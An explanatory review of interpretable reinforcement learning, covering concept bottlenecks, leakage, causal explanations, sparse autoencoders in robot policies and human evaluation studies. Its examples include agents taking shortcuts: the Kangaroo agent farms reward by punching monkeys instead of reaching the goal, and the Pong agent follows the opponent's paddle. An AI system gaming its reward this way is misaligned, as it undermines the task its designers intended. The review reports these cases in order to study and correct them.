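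The researchers also skipped the hardest part of the first stage, because their program read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. To imitate the errors of a real detector, they hid 5% of the objects and shifted the positions by a few pixels. Agents with the neural network still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The tree of an unguided SCoBot showed that the agent moved according to the height of its opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball. Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of 99.6% between the height of the ball and that of the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

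To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to about the level of random play. Heat maps of the deep agents had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from sensible play. When they deleted the opponent from the list of objects, the resulting SCoBot could play both versions of the game.

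Other corrections took more work. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to a captive joey, but agents earned more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. An extra reward for progress towards the joey solved this. Named features make a correction easy to express, but it can still have unintended effects. In Skiing, the researchers first added a reward based on the distances to the two flags of a gate, and the agent learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed as well.

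### Easier games, lower scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar shortcuts in many more games. Its HackAtari software changes a game's memory while the game runs. It can recolour objects, stop all the cars in a road-crossing game or remove the enemies from Kangaroo. Most of the changes make the game easier for a person, or at least no harder. About 130 people each learned one of 15 games and then played a changed version without further practice. The players' average scores rose in 13 games and fell in two.

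The agents mostly got worse. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, 20%, and lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Agents that work with objects hardly reacted to changes of colour, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores a lot. Agents with smaller drops don't necessarily score higher. IMPALA, which learns from pixels, lost more than half its score in ten of the 15 games, yet across a wider set of changes it still averaged above expert human players.

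Blüml and colleagues take the drops as evidence of shortcuts. In some cases the agent may instead lack experience, since an agent trained only with moving cars has never seen parked ones. Either way, a rule can be bad even if its features are well named. Suppose the paddle in the catching game always started in the middle during training. A tree might learn to go left whenever the block is in the left third of the screen. Every feature in that tree would be correctly named, but the rule would fail if the paddle started at the left edge.

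### How many labels an agent needs

SCoBots got their concepts from the game's memory, but camera images don come with labeled concepts. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of images that someone has to label. On the paper's tasks, an earlier method that labels every image the agent sees used between 1 million and 15 million labels, while LICORICE used 300 to 5,000.

It saves labels in three ways. First, it alternates between training $g$ on labelled images and training $f$ with $g$ frozen, because a better policy reaches situations that an early one never saw. Second, it keeps only a random 2% or 10% of the images as candidates, since consecutive images are nearly identical. Third, it trains five versions of $g$ and requests labels where they disagree most. For concepts with a fixed set of values, the measure of disagreement is

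$$\alpha = 1 - \text{share of versions that give the commonest answer}$$

If three versions put the block in column 12 and two put it in column 13, $\alpha$ is 0.4.

The next table compares exact labels with labels from GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024. Rewards are fractions of the reward an agent earns when it receives the true concepts. Errors are the fraction of concept values that are wrong, except in PixelCartPole, where they are mean squared errors.

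| Task | Labels | Reward, exact labels | Concept error, exact labels | Reward, GPT-4o labels | Concept error, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 100% | 0.02 | 6% | 0.25 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 5% | 83% | 31% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 99% | 0% | 88% | 13% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 5% | 22% | 98% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 24% | 13% | 71% |

The choice of which images to label matters. In DoorKey, an agent that used its 300 labels on the first 300 images earned only 46% of the maximum. The simulators supplied exact labels in place of human ones, so the experiments show how few labels are enough if they are correct. They don't measure how long people would take to label the images or how often they would make mistakes.

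GPT-4o did best on small grids. It had trouble with speeds, which require comparing several frames, and with positions that can take hundreds of values. In DoorKey, it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Ye and colleagues give two examples in which correcting that concept alone changed the agent's action. Vision-language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these figures probably understate what a current one could do.

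In the Pong experiments, reward was a poor measure of concept accuracy. The agent earned the full reward although 24% of its concept values were wrong, and an agent that used all its labels on the first 5,000 images earned 98% of the full reward with 54% wrong. Many of the wrong values may be close to the correct ones, because a value counts as correct only if it matches exactly. Still, someone who reads these values as an explanation would often read a wrong number.

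If labels are unreliable, a designer can also drop the bottleneck. In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model mark the object that a robot should handle, such as the door handle of a microwave. The agent learns to predict the marked area as a side task. With these imperfect marks, it did better than all the comparison methods in four of five simulated tasks. However, its actions can depend on anything in the image, so the predicted area doesn't fully explain them.

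### When a named feature carries other information

A concept network often outputs a probability, such as 0.9 for "yes", instead of a yes or no. The exact number can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. Researchers call this leakage.

For example, suppose the catching agent has a single concept, "the block is in the lower half of the screen". We leave out moments when the block is directly overhead, so the best move is left half of the time and right the other half, whatever the block's height. Training could produce these values:

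| Position of the block | Value of "lower half" | Rounded | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to the left | 0.9 | yes | left |
| Low, to the right | 0.8 | yes | right |
| High, to the left | 0.2 | no | left |
| High, to the right | 0.1 | no | right |

The concept is correct every time, and the agent can move perfectly by learning what the four numbers stand for. With the rounded values it could only guess. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

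$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

where $y$ is the right answer, $c$ the yes-or-no concept and $\hat c$ its soft value. $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Here it is 1 bit given the plain concept and 0 given the soft value, so the leakage is 1 bit, which is everything the agent needs to choose its move.

A reader would conclude that the agent goes left because the block is low. Correcting a value can also make the agent do worse. Suppose the network mistakes a low block on the right for a high one and outputs 0.1. The agent correctly goes right. Someone then notices the error and sets the value to 1. The nearest familiar value is 0.9, so the agent goes left and may miss the block.

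Training $g$ and $f$ together encourages leakage, because any extra information helps $f$. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even when the concept network was trained first, without regard to the task. One test, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also discusses, was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4". With yes-or-no concept values, the answer is certain for two of the ten digits and a guess for the rest, which gives 60% accuracy if all digits are equally common. Soft values allow higher accuracy, because a 5 and a 0 resemble a 3 to different degrees.

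In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used random strings of letters as "concepts" and still classified more than 85% of images correctly in a test with 100 classes. Terms from Roman law worked as well. Many recent bottlenecks compute the concepts from the image features with one matrix, $W_c$, and the answer from the concepts with another, $W_f$. This is the same as multiplying the features by the single matrix $W_f W_c$, so the concepts need not matter.

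The simplest remedy is to pass on only plain yes-or-no values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that leakage is then impossible by definition, provided the concepts are also learned separately from the task. LICORICE comes close to this in four of its five tasks, where $f$ receives only the likeliest value of each concept. Researchers have proposed several other remedies for soft values:

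- Tapli and colleagues insert a nonlinear step before the concepts, so that the two matrices no longer merge. They also check a list of concepts before training, by measuring whether a few concepts stand out for each image or all respond about equally.
- *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a measure of leakage to the training loss. It reports a better balance of accuracy, correct concepts and low leakage than earlier methods, which typically lost accuracy.
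- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images. The labels then carry no information about the image, so accuracy above chance must come from leakage. A popular method that gets its concepts without human labels leaked strongly.

Preventing leakage lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) trained models to recognise bird species from 22 concepts. A strict model, which had no leakage, was right 47.6% of the time, and a model with 500 additional unnamed features was right 73.3% of the time. The larger model was trained to answer well when all 22 concepts are set to their true values, so it still responds to corrections. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted features for each species,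 while two training runs of the strict model shared 4.5.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that such leakage can be benign. The model seems to use the named concepts in the usual way, but comparing the top five weights does not measure the combined effect of 500 small contributions. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy come largely from features that no reader can interpret.

In practice, people correct only a few of the 22 concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model is arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions for benign leakage. Partial corrections can also do harm without any leakage. Suppose the paddle is in column 5 and the block in column 2, but $g$ reads both three columns too far to the right, as 8 and 5. The agent correctly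 goes left. If someone corrects only the paddle's column, both values are 5 and the agent stays where it is.

Verghese and colleagues therefore require that correcting one more concept never raises the average loss:

$$R_{S \cup \{i\}} \le R_S$$

Here $R_S$ is the average loss after someone has corrected the concepts in the set $S$. They penalise violations during training. Combined with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, this penalty made harmful corrections much rarer and smaller, with little effect on accuracy. Ye and colleagues gave LICORICE a gentler test. They changed concept values at random, then corrected them one by one, and the reward rose. But they corrected the most helpful concepts first, an order that a user wouldn't know.

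### CausalXRL: named features for the explanation only

In CausalXRL, Zhang and colleagues do not restrict the agent and use named features only to explain it. They use features chosen by experts, such as the unit counts in MicroRTS, because discovered features would still need manual work. Even readable raw measurements are no substitute, because some tasks have too many for a person to take in.

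CausalXRL records the features while the trained agent plays, then looks for causes among them. For every pair of features, it fits a model that predicts the change in the second from the value of the first, with the other features held fixed. It draws an arrow from the first to the second if the effect is reliably above or below zero. With $n$ features there are about $n^2$ pairs, or 196 for 14 features. The usual methods test whether features are independent given sets of other features, and their worst case grows as $n^{k+2}$, where $k$ is the largest number of direct neighbours that any feature has. For 14 features and $k = 3$, that is 537,824. Counting pairs slightly understates how CausalXRL's computation grows, because each model also gets more inputs as $n$ grows.

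One graph summarises all the recorded games. A second kind of graph shows the strength of each arrow at a particular moment, so a user can ask what would happen with, for example, one more barracks. To test fidelity, the researchers predicted the agent's action from the features whose arrows point to it.

| Task | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | Time for CausalXRL's graph | Time for the faster standard method |
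|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 0.1 s | 0.8 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 0.3 s | 5.1 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 0.5 s | 8.7 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 0.5 s | 7.4 s |

CausalXRL matched the agent better than a decision tree did in three of the four tasks. But the test covered only moments when the graph contained a cause of the action. It also used the tasks' original state features, so it didn't measure how well the experts' vocabulary captures the agent's behaviour.

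The arrows depend on that vocabulary because the method assumes that the list contains every factor that influences both a cause and its effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore added elapsed time, since two kinds of unit may become common at the same stage of a game without affecting each other. The arrows also depend on the threshold. In the paper's example, raising it from 90% to the standard 95% removed the arrow from the enemy's barracks to its heavy units, even though barracks produce heavy units in the game.

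Eight experienced players of strategy games then used the tool to predict what would happen next in a game, either with CausalXRL's graph of the moment or with Shapley values and access to earlier moments. They were right in all eight cases with the graph and in four of eight without it. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. Even if all the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. Players with the graph could also read one answer almost directly from its arrows, because the question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units.

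The players gave the graphs of single moments average ratings between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for understanding and trust. The overall graph scored 4.5 for understanding but 3.75 for whether it contained enough information. Although the boxes had familiar names, one player thought two negative arrows between heavy and ranged units were a contradiction, until the experimenter explained that they showed a trade-off in what the agent builds.

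### Who chooses the words

In SCoBots and LICORICE, the researchers chose the concepts. Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure for a group of experts. Each expert first watches recordings of the agent and proposes features alone. The experts then argue about conflicting proposals while looking at the same scenes, so that one person with a good counterexample can change the others' minds. Finally, they vote on each feature, and the score of feature $j$ is

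$$S_j = \frac{\sum_i c_{ij}\, v_{ij}}{\sum_i c_{ij}}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if expert $i$ accepts the feature and 0 otherwise, and $c_{ij}$ is that expert's confidence. If one expert accepts a feature with confidence 0.9 and two reject it with confidence 0.3 each, the score is 0.6, and the feature passes a threshold of one half against the majority. Afterwards, the researchers check on new scenes that the program measures what the experts meant.

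In this procedure, experts say what they understand, but the eventual readers may be beginners, managers or people affected by the agent's decisions. Those readers should have a say too, at least by trying out the definitions. Experts are also likely to name what guides good human play, but an agent may rely on something else.

Named features are clearly worth the effort when a program can compute them exactly, as with unit counts in MicroRTS, and when someone will use them to correct the agent. They are not worth it when labels are unreliable or when nobody knows what the agent's decisions depend on. Methods such as Action-Controllable Factorization could reduce the work, because people would only have to name variables that the encoder had already separated.

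The Pong case also suggests starting with a longer list of features than seems necessary. Most designers would probably have left out the opponent's paddle, since a player only needs to watch the ball. The resulting agent would have been sound, but it wouldn't have revealed what the ordinary deep agents were doing. A longer list does take more computation. In Kangaroo, a SCoBot trained for 21 hours with the full set of concepts and 6 hours with the pruned one. The extra hours are reasonable for an agent that people intend to inspect, and designers can shorten the list once they have seen which features the agent uses.

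## Features found inside agents that are already trained

A concept bottleneck fixes an agent's features before training. Researchers can instead train the agent without constraints, record its network's activity while it acts, and look for readable features in the recordings. This doesn't reduce the agent's performance, and it may reveal features that no designer would have listed. But the network was not trained to keep such features separate.

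### Maps of a network's activity

In *Graying the black box*, an early example, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied deep Q-networks, which learn action values from the pixels of Atari games. They recorded 120,000 game states, each as 512 numbers from the network's last hidden layer. They then used the t-SNE algorithm to draw a two-dimensional map that places states with similar network activity close together.

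In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball bounces above the bricks. The moments on the map formed clusters that behaved like groups of states. The agent stayed within three clusters until it had dug a tunnel on the left, then moved to others that differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks. A bug in the emulator sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. These moments had their own cluster, with values as high as those for a finished tunnel, which suggests that the network grouped moments by what could happen next as well as by how they looked.

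The maps also exposed weaknesses in the agents. In Seaquest, a submarine earns a large bonus for rescuing divers. The network separated moments with a diver on board from those without, but having one on board didn't raise its value estimates, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

The clusters had no labels, so the researchers wrote programs that extracted features such as the ball's position, the number of missing bricks and whether a tunnel existed, then coloured the map by each feature in turn. They found these hand-made features very powerful but laborious to create, so they also built a graph automatically, with 15 to 25 groups and arrows for the agent's transitions between them. For Breakout, the graph reproduced most of the structure they had found by hand. But it showed each group as an average image instead of a name, so a person still had to work out what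 the group meant.

### Thousands of features, few active at once

A cluster gives each moment a single label, but several facts can matter at once, such as where the ball is and whether the tunnel is finished. Individual neurons are also hard to label, because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more quantities than a layer has neurons by storing each one as a direction spread over many neurons.

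A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its input is the activity $x$ of one layer of the trained network. The encoder gives every feature $i$ an activation $\alpha_i$, which is zero or positive, and the decoder rebuilds the layer's activity as

$$\hat x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the feature's direction, with length 1, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

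$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. The method needs no labels and doesn't change the agent.

Suppose a layer of the catching agent has two neurons but represents three facts: the block is to the left, overhead or to the right. It could store them as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron then responds to all three facts and the second to two. A sparse autoencoder can give each fact its own feature. When the block is on the right, multiplying the activity by each direction gives −0.5, −0.5 and 1. The encoder replaces negative results with zero, so only the feature for "right" is active. Features that point along the neurons' own axes could also rebuild this activity, but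 two would have to be active, with a total activity of 1.37 instead of 1. The penalty therefore favours one feature per fact. The example works this neatly because only one of the three facts can be true at a time.

A sparse autoencoder has many features, most of them at zero, whereas a low-dimensional learned state has few features and usually uses them all. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to OpenVLA, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The autoencoder converted 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, of which about 64 were active at a time.

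An explanation of one moment can therefore be short even though the representation is large. For planning, a code eight times as long as the original is worse than the original, and explaining the whole policy could require a large part of the dictionary. Explaining even one moment takes more reading than 64 features would, because the policy computes a separate list of numbers for each image patch and word, and each list has its own active features.

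### Features that accompany an event

The simplest way to name a feature is to look at when it is active. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* for an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets according to one of two hidden rules. No shape goes into the same bucket under both rules. The only feedback is whether the game accepts each move, so the agent's first move is a guess, and after a rejection it switches to the other rule. Its weights no longer change, so it must infer the rule from the history of moves in its input.

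For each shape and bucket, the researchers selected features with a precision of at least 80%, meaning that the agent was choosing that shape or bucket at least 80% of the times the feature was active. At least one selected feature was active in 79% of the decisions involving a given shape and in all of the decisions involving a given bucket. But when any of a bucket's selected features was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time. Precision can drop when features are combined because each one can be wrong on different occasions, so their errors add up.

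Some individual features had a clear pattern. One was active when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected from a first guess between two rules. Another was active when the agent correctly put a square in bucket 2, which only the other rule allows.

The autoencoder's loss included a term for predicting the agent's action scores, so training itself favoured features that help predict the agent's choices. Tan and colleagues also report no test in which they changed a feature. Their results show that the network contains information about the chosen shape and bucket, but not that the agent uses these features to choose.

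It is also unclear whether features that accompany failure contribute to it. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten simulated tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. The feature tended to be active while the robot was almost motionless near the object. It may have contributed to the failures or only reflected that the arm had stopped.

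Rogers and colleagues also predicted failure from all the features together. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.81 for the sparse features and 0.80 for the raw activity. They also restarted attempts from saved moments to estimate when each failure became unavoidable. Before that point, the AUROC for the sparse features was 0.71, so a warning could come in time to help, even if nobody knows what causes the failure.

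In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) sorted features from seven robot policies into memorised, reactive and predictive ones. They based these categories on statistics about the features' activity, so a policy doesn't necessarily use a "predictive" feature to plan ahead.

### Changing a feature and watching the robot

Suppose a feature of the catching agent is active whenever the block is on the left, and we force it to be active while the block is on the right. If the paddle then goes left, the feature influences the move as a "block on the left" feature should. If the paddle still goes right, the feature may be a by-product, or the network may store the same information elsewhere. If the paddle moves erratically, this shows only that the network is easy to disrupt.

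Jin and colleagues ran interventions on robot policies without naming the features first. Their program finds key points in the path of the robot's hand and groups similar ones into events, such as grasping or releasing an object. It then ranks features by how closely their activity follows a brief pulse or a step up or down at these events. To test a feature, the researchers subtract its contribution from the layer's activity:

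$$x' = x - \alpha_i u_i$$

This preserves the part of the activity that the autoencoder can't rebuild, which can be small but essential. At one layer of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, but the policy failed every task when it ran on the reconstruction alone.

The table gives the robots' success rates after a single feature is removed, averaged over the top few features in each ranking. The other policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, has a "backbone" that processes images and language and an "action expert" that produces the movements. The ranges cover four layers.

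| Part of the policy | No feature removed | Feature that changes at events | Feature most active overall | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, backbone | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, action expert | 96.4% | 0–15.2% | 0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, the events were a good guide to which features matter. In the action expert, removing any highly ranked feature nearly always made the robot fail, whichever ranking it came from. These failures show that the features affect behaviour but give little evidence of what they mean. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, removing a feature harmed other tasks about as much as the task it was selected for.

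Smaller changes were more informative. Multiplying one feature in the action expert by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher on average, and all 20 attempts still succeeded. Another feature added 6.1 cm, but it came from the random sample, not the rankings. When a real robot had to approach chips of a given colour, suppressing selected features left its hand further from those chips. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear what individual features mean.

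### Explaining a robot's failures

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) both named features and intervened on them. They began with a list of concepts that a simulator can check at every step, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active and the feature was active in a large enough share of the cases where the concept was true. The name then had to pass the same test on new attempts, with a precision of at least 90%.

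Names for OpenVLA's features passed tests on new starting positions and on a new task. When the researchers applied the same rule to individual neurons, random directions and a sparse autoencoder for an untrained copy of the policy, no names passed.

Holding a named feature at a high value throughout an attempt tests whether the policy acts through that feature. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movement concepts. The arm moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% without the intervention.

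In $\pi_{0.5}$, the arm moved along the named axis but in the wrong direction. Holding the feature for movement along +x at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while random features gave 48%. The name correctly describes when the feature is active, and the feature affects the arm, but using the name to steer the robot would send it the wrong way. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal in directions they fitted using labels, so they attribute it to the way $\pi_{0.5}$ encodes its decisions.

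The named features also feed a failure alarm. Its score $s$ is a weighted sum of measures $z_j$ of the features' recent activity, so its difference from the average score $\bar s$ in successful attempts splits exactly into separate contributions:

$$s - \bar s = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j - \bar z_j)$$

If "the gripper closes next" is active while "the gripper is near the bowl" is not, these two concepts may contribute most to the alarm. A language model then turns the record into a short note, such as "The policy was about to close the gripper too early."

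For $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, the alarm had an AUROC of 0.991 and raised half as many false alarms as one that used the raw activity, which had an AUROC of 0.988. The explanations were much less reliable. The note gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts for covering too few phases of the tasks.

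On a physical robot, the note was right for 3 of the 8 scorable failures in a task with a pot and a stove. The main alarms there did not clearly beat chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contained little of each failure. The researchers haven't yet tested the named features by intervention on the robot.

### Doubts about the benchmarks

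Most benchmarks for sparse autoencoders use language models, and researchers have questioned in several papers what the scores mean. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. One of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered 43% of the directions. The other three explained about 71% of the variance but recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them the most common ones, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain rare failures.

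They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values. These controls scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The controls scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output without changing others. The 0.73 score came from a control whose directions could move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. With completely fixed directions, the score was between 0.57 and 0.62. Training helps, but a high score alone is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

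*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, autoencoders for networks with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks.

The benchmarks can also rank autoencoders wrongly. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* One test measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier. On artificial data, it ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true directions, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Only 7 of 34 metrics could reliably separate similar designs, and four of those seven measure reconstruction, which can be good even when most of the true features are missing. The most reliable test of feature quality checks how well a few features predict labels across 113 datasets.

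Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that simple methods were better than sparse autoencoders at steering a language model towards a topic. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features using topic tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering then worked almost as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, but still not as well as asking the model to include the topic. Poor labels therefore probably explain part of the *AxBench* result. However, Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength of each feature separately, while *AxBench* used one strength for all features.

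Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. The robot experiments avoid some of the problems because they measure what the arm does. Ahmed and colleagues also compared their features with random directions and an untrained policy, which makes it unlikely that the names they gave the features arose by chance. But they didn't compare them with an autoencoder whose directions stay close to random starting points, which was the hardest control to beat in language models.

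Methods that start from a list of concepts can't label features that people have no word for yet, such as the chess ideas that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters.

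## Studies of whether people understand the features

A learned feature can match the true state perfectly and still be hard for people to use. In the dSprites images of a moving shape, for example, a feature equal to the shape's angle of rotation is perfectly disentangled. But a shape turned by 1 degree looks almost the same as one turned by 359 degrees, although the feature is near its minimum in one image and near its maximum in the other. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, asked people whether such features were low, medium or high in a given image. For angles, the answers were often little better than guesses. The researchers knew of no earlier work that had compared disentanglement scores with what people understand.

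### Tasks that test understanding

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation. Ratings of understanding or trust are opinions, which can depend on how a question is worded and who answers it. The table shows some suitable tasks applied to the catching game.

| Task | Example in the catching game | How someone could succeed without understanding |
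|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Say whether the paddle will go left, go right or stay | Guess, or assume that the agent plays well |
| Find a change that would alter the action | Move the block until the agent would go right | Copy the answer, if the explanation contains it |
| Rebuild an example by adjusting features | Move sliders until the picture matches a target | Try each slider and keep whatever helps |
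| Find the cause of a fault | Work out why the paddle misses blocks near a wall | Guess from a short list of causes |
| Perform better oneself | Catch more blocks after watching the agent | Improve through practice alone |

A comparison group that gets no explanation, or a different one, shows how well people can answer without understanding the features. Anyone who knows the catching game can predict a good agent's moves, so researchers learn more by asking about moments when the agent's rule and ordinary good play lead to different moves. For example, they could ask what the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle would do when the ball is high and the opponent's paddle is low.

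Single moves are less informative in long tasks, where an agent may take hundreds of actions to reach its goal. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking people what the goal is. Researchers can train several agents on different rewards and have people match each agent to a description, much as in the Pac-Man study of strategic states. Answers about intermediate goals are harder to mark, because researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's intermediate goals.

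### Rebuilding an image with sliders

In Ross and colleagues' main task, each participant saw a starting image, a target image and one slider per learned feature. Moving a slider changed the starting image at once, because a decoder $g$ redrew it from the new feature values $z$. The participant had to reach

$$d\big(g(z),\, x'\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $x'$ is the target and $d$ is the share of the relevant pixels on which the two images disagree. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the images had to agree on 90% of them. After 30 seconds of trying, people could skip to the next target.

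The researchers used two datasets, dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a sine wave. Both datasets have five true variables. The researchers recruited 90 people online, of whom 30 did the slider task, 15 with each dataset. Each of the 30 used three sets of five features: the true variables, an autoencoder's features and a variational autoencoder's features.

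| Features | Disentanglement score, dSprites | Targets rebuilt, dSprites | Disentanglement score, Sinelines | Targets rebuilt, Sinelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 0.21 | 34% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 0.40 | 63% |
| True variables | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 83% |

Disentangled features were much easier to use. The difference between the autoencoder and the true variables is statistically clear in both datasets, but it is less certain that the variational autoencoder falls between them. Even with the true variables, people failed to rebuild a quarter of the dSprites targets within the time limit.

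Three people also talked through the tasks aloud. One was confused that two of the variational autoencoder's sliders moved the shape diagonally. These features resemble $u$ and $v$, the rotated columns of the catching game. Someone who knows the formula can easily move only the block one column to the right by raising both $u$ and $v$ by 0.71, but anyone else has to search for the right combination.

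The other 60 people did the task with low, medium and high values, using example images as a guide, but it didn't separate the models reliably. In one version with Sinelines, people were right 81% of the time about the autoencoder's features and 65% of the time about the true variables. Those who talked through this task said they matched pictures by eye without working out what a feature meant. The autoencoder's examples of high and low values varied so little that matching was sometimes trivial. A test on people can therefore be as misleading as a score if they can pass it without thinking about the features.

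Ross and colleagues then used handwritten digits, which have no known true variables. Another 105 people, 15 per model, each tried to rebuild seven digits with one set of features. With five features, they succeeded 38% of the time with the autoencoder and 40% with the variational autoencoder. They succeeded 62% of the time with a method that trains its features to be statistically independent, and 73% with a version that also learns from digit labels and gives the digit its own set of buttons. The researchers excluded anyone who rebuilt no digits. With ten features, this left 42% of the autoencoder's users but 88% of the labelled version's, so the results probably understate the difference.

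This study is also relevant to Lesort and colleagues' rule that more dimensions make a representation less interpretable. Going from five to ten features hardly changed the success rate, which fell from 73% to 71% with the labelled version and from 38% to 35% with the autoencoder. In separate sessions with ten students, however, those who used ten features of the labelled version agreed less that they understood them, with an average rating of 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.6 among those who used five. Each average comes from only five students, but the results suggest that people can work with features they don't feel they understand.

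The students could also type a name next to each slider. Their names largely agreed for one feature of the labelled version ("ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation" and "rotate") but not for another ("up", "Widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus"). Hardly anyone named the autoencoder's features. Students who couldn't work out what the sliders did moved them one after another while watching the percentage of agreement, and one said you could hold a conversation while doing this.

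This study did not include an agent. A person could learn which slider moves the block without learning how an agent uses the block's position.

### Learning to play from explanations

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, tested whether people play a game better after an agent has explained its moves. Their program has one encoder for a game position and the move just made, and another for a sentence that explains the move. If $s_i$ and $e_i$ are the two outputs for example $i$, training minimises

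$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\lVert s_i - e_i\rVert - y_i\big)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. Matching pairs end up close together and mismatched pairs about one unit apart. To explain a new move, the program picks the sentence closest to it in this joint space.

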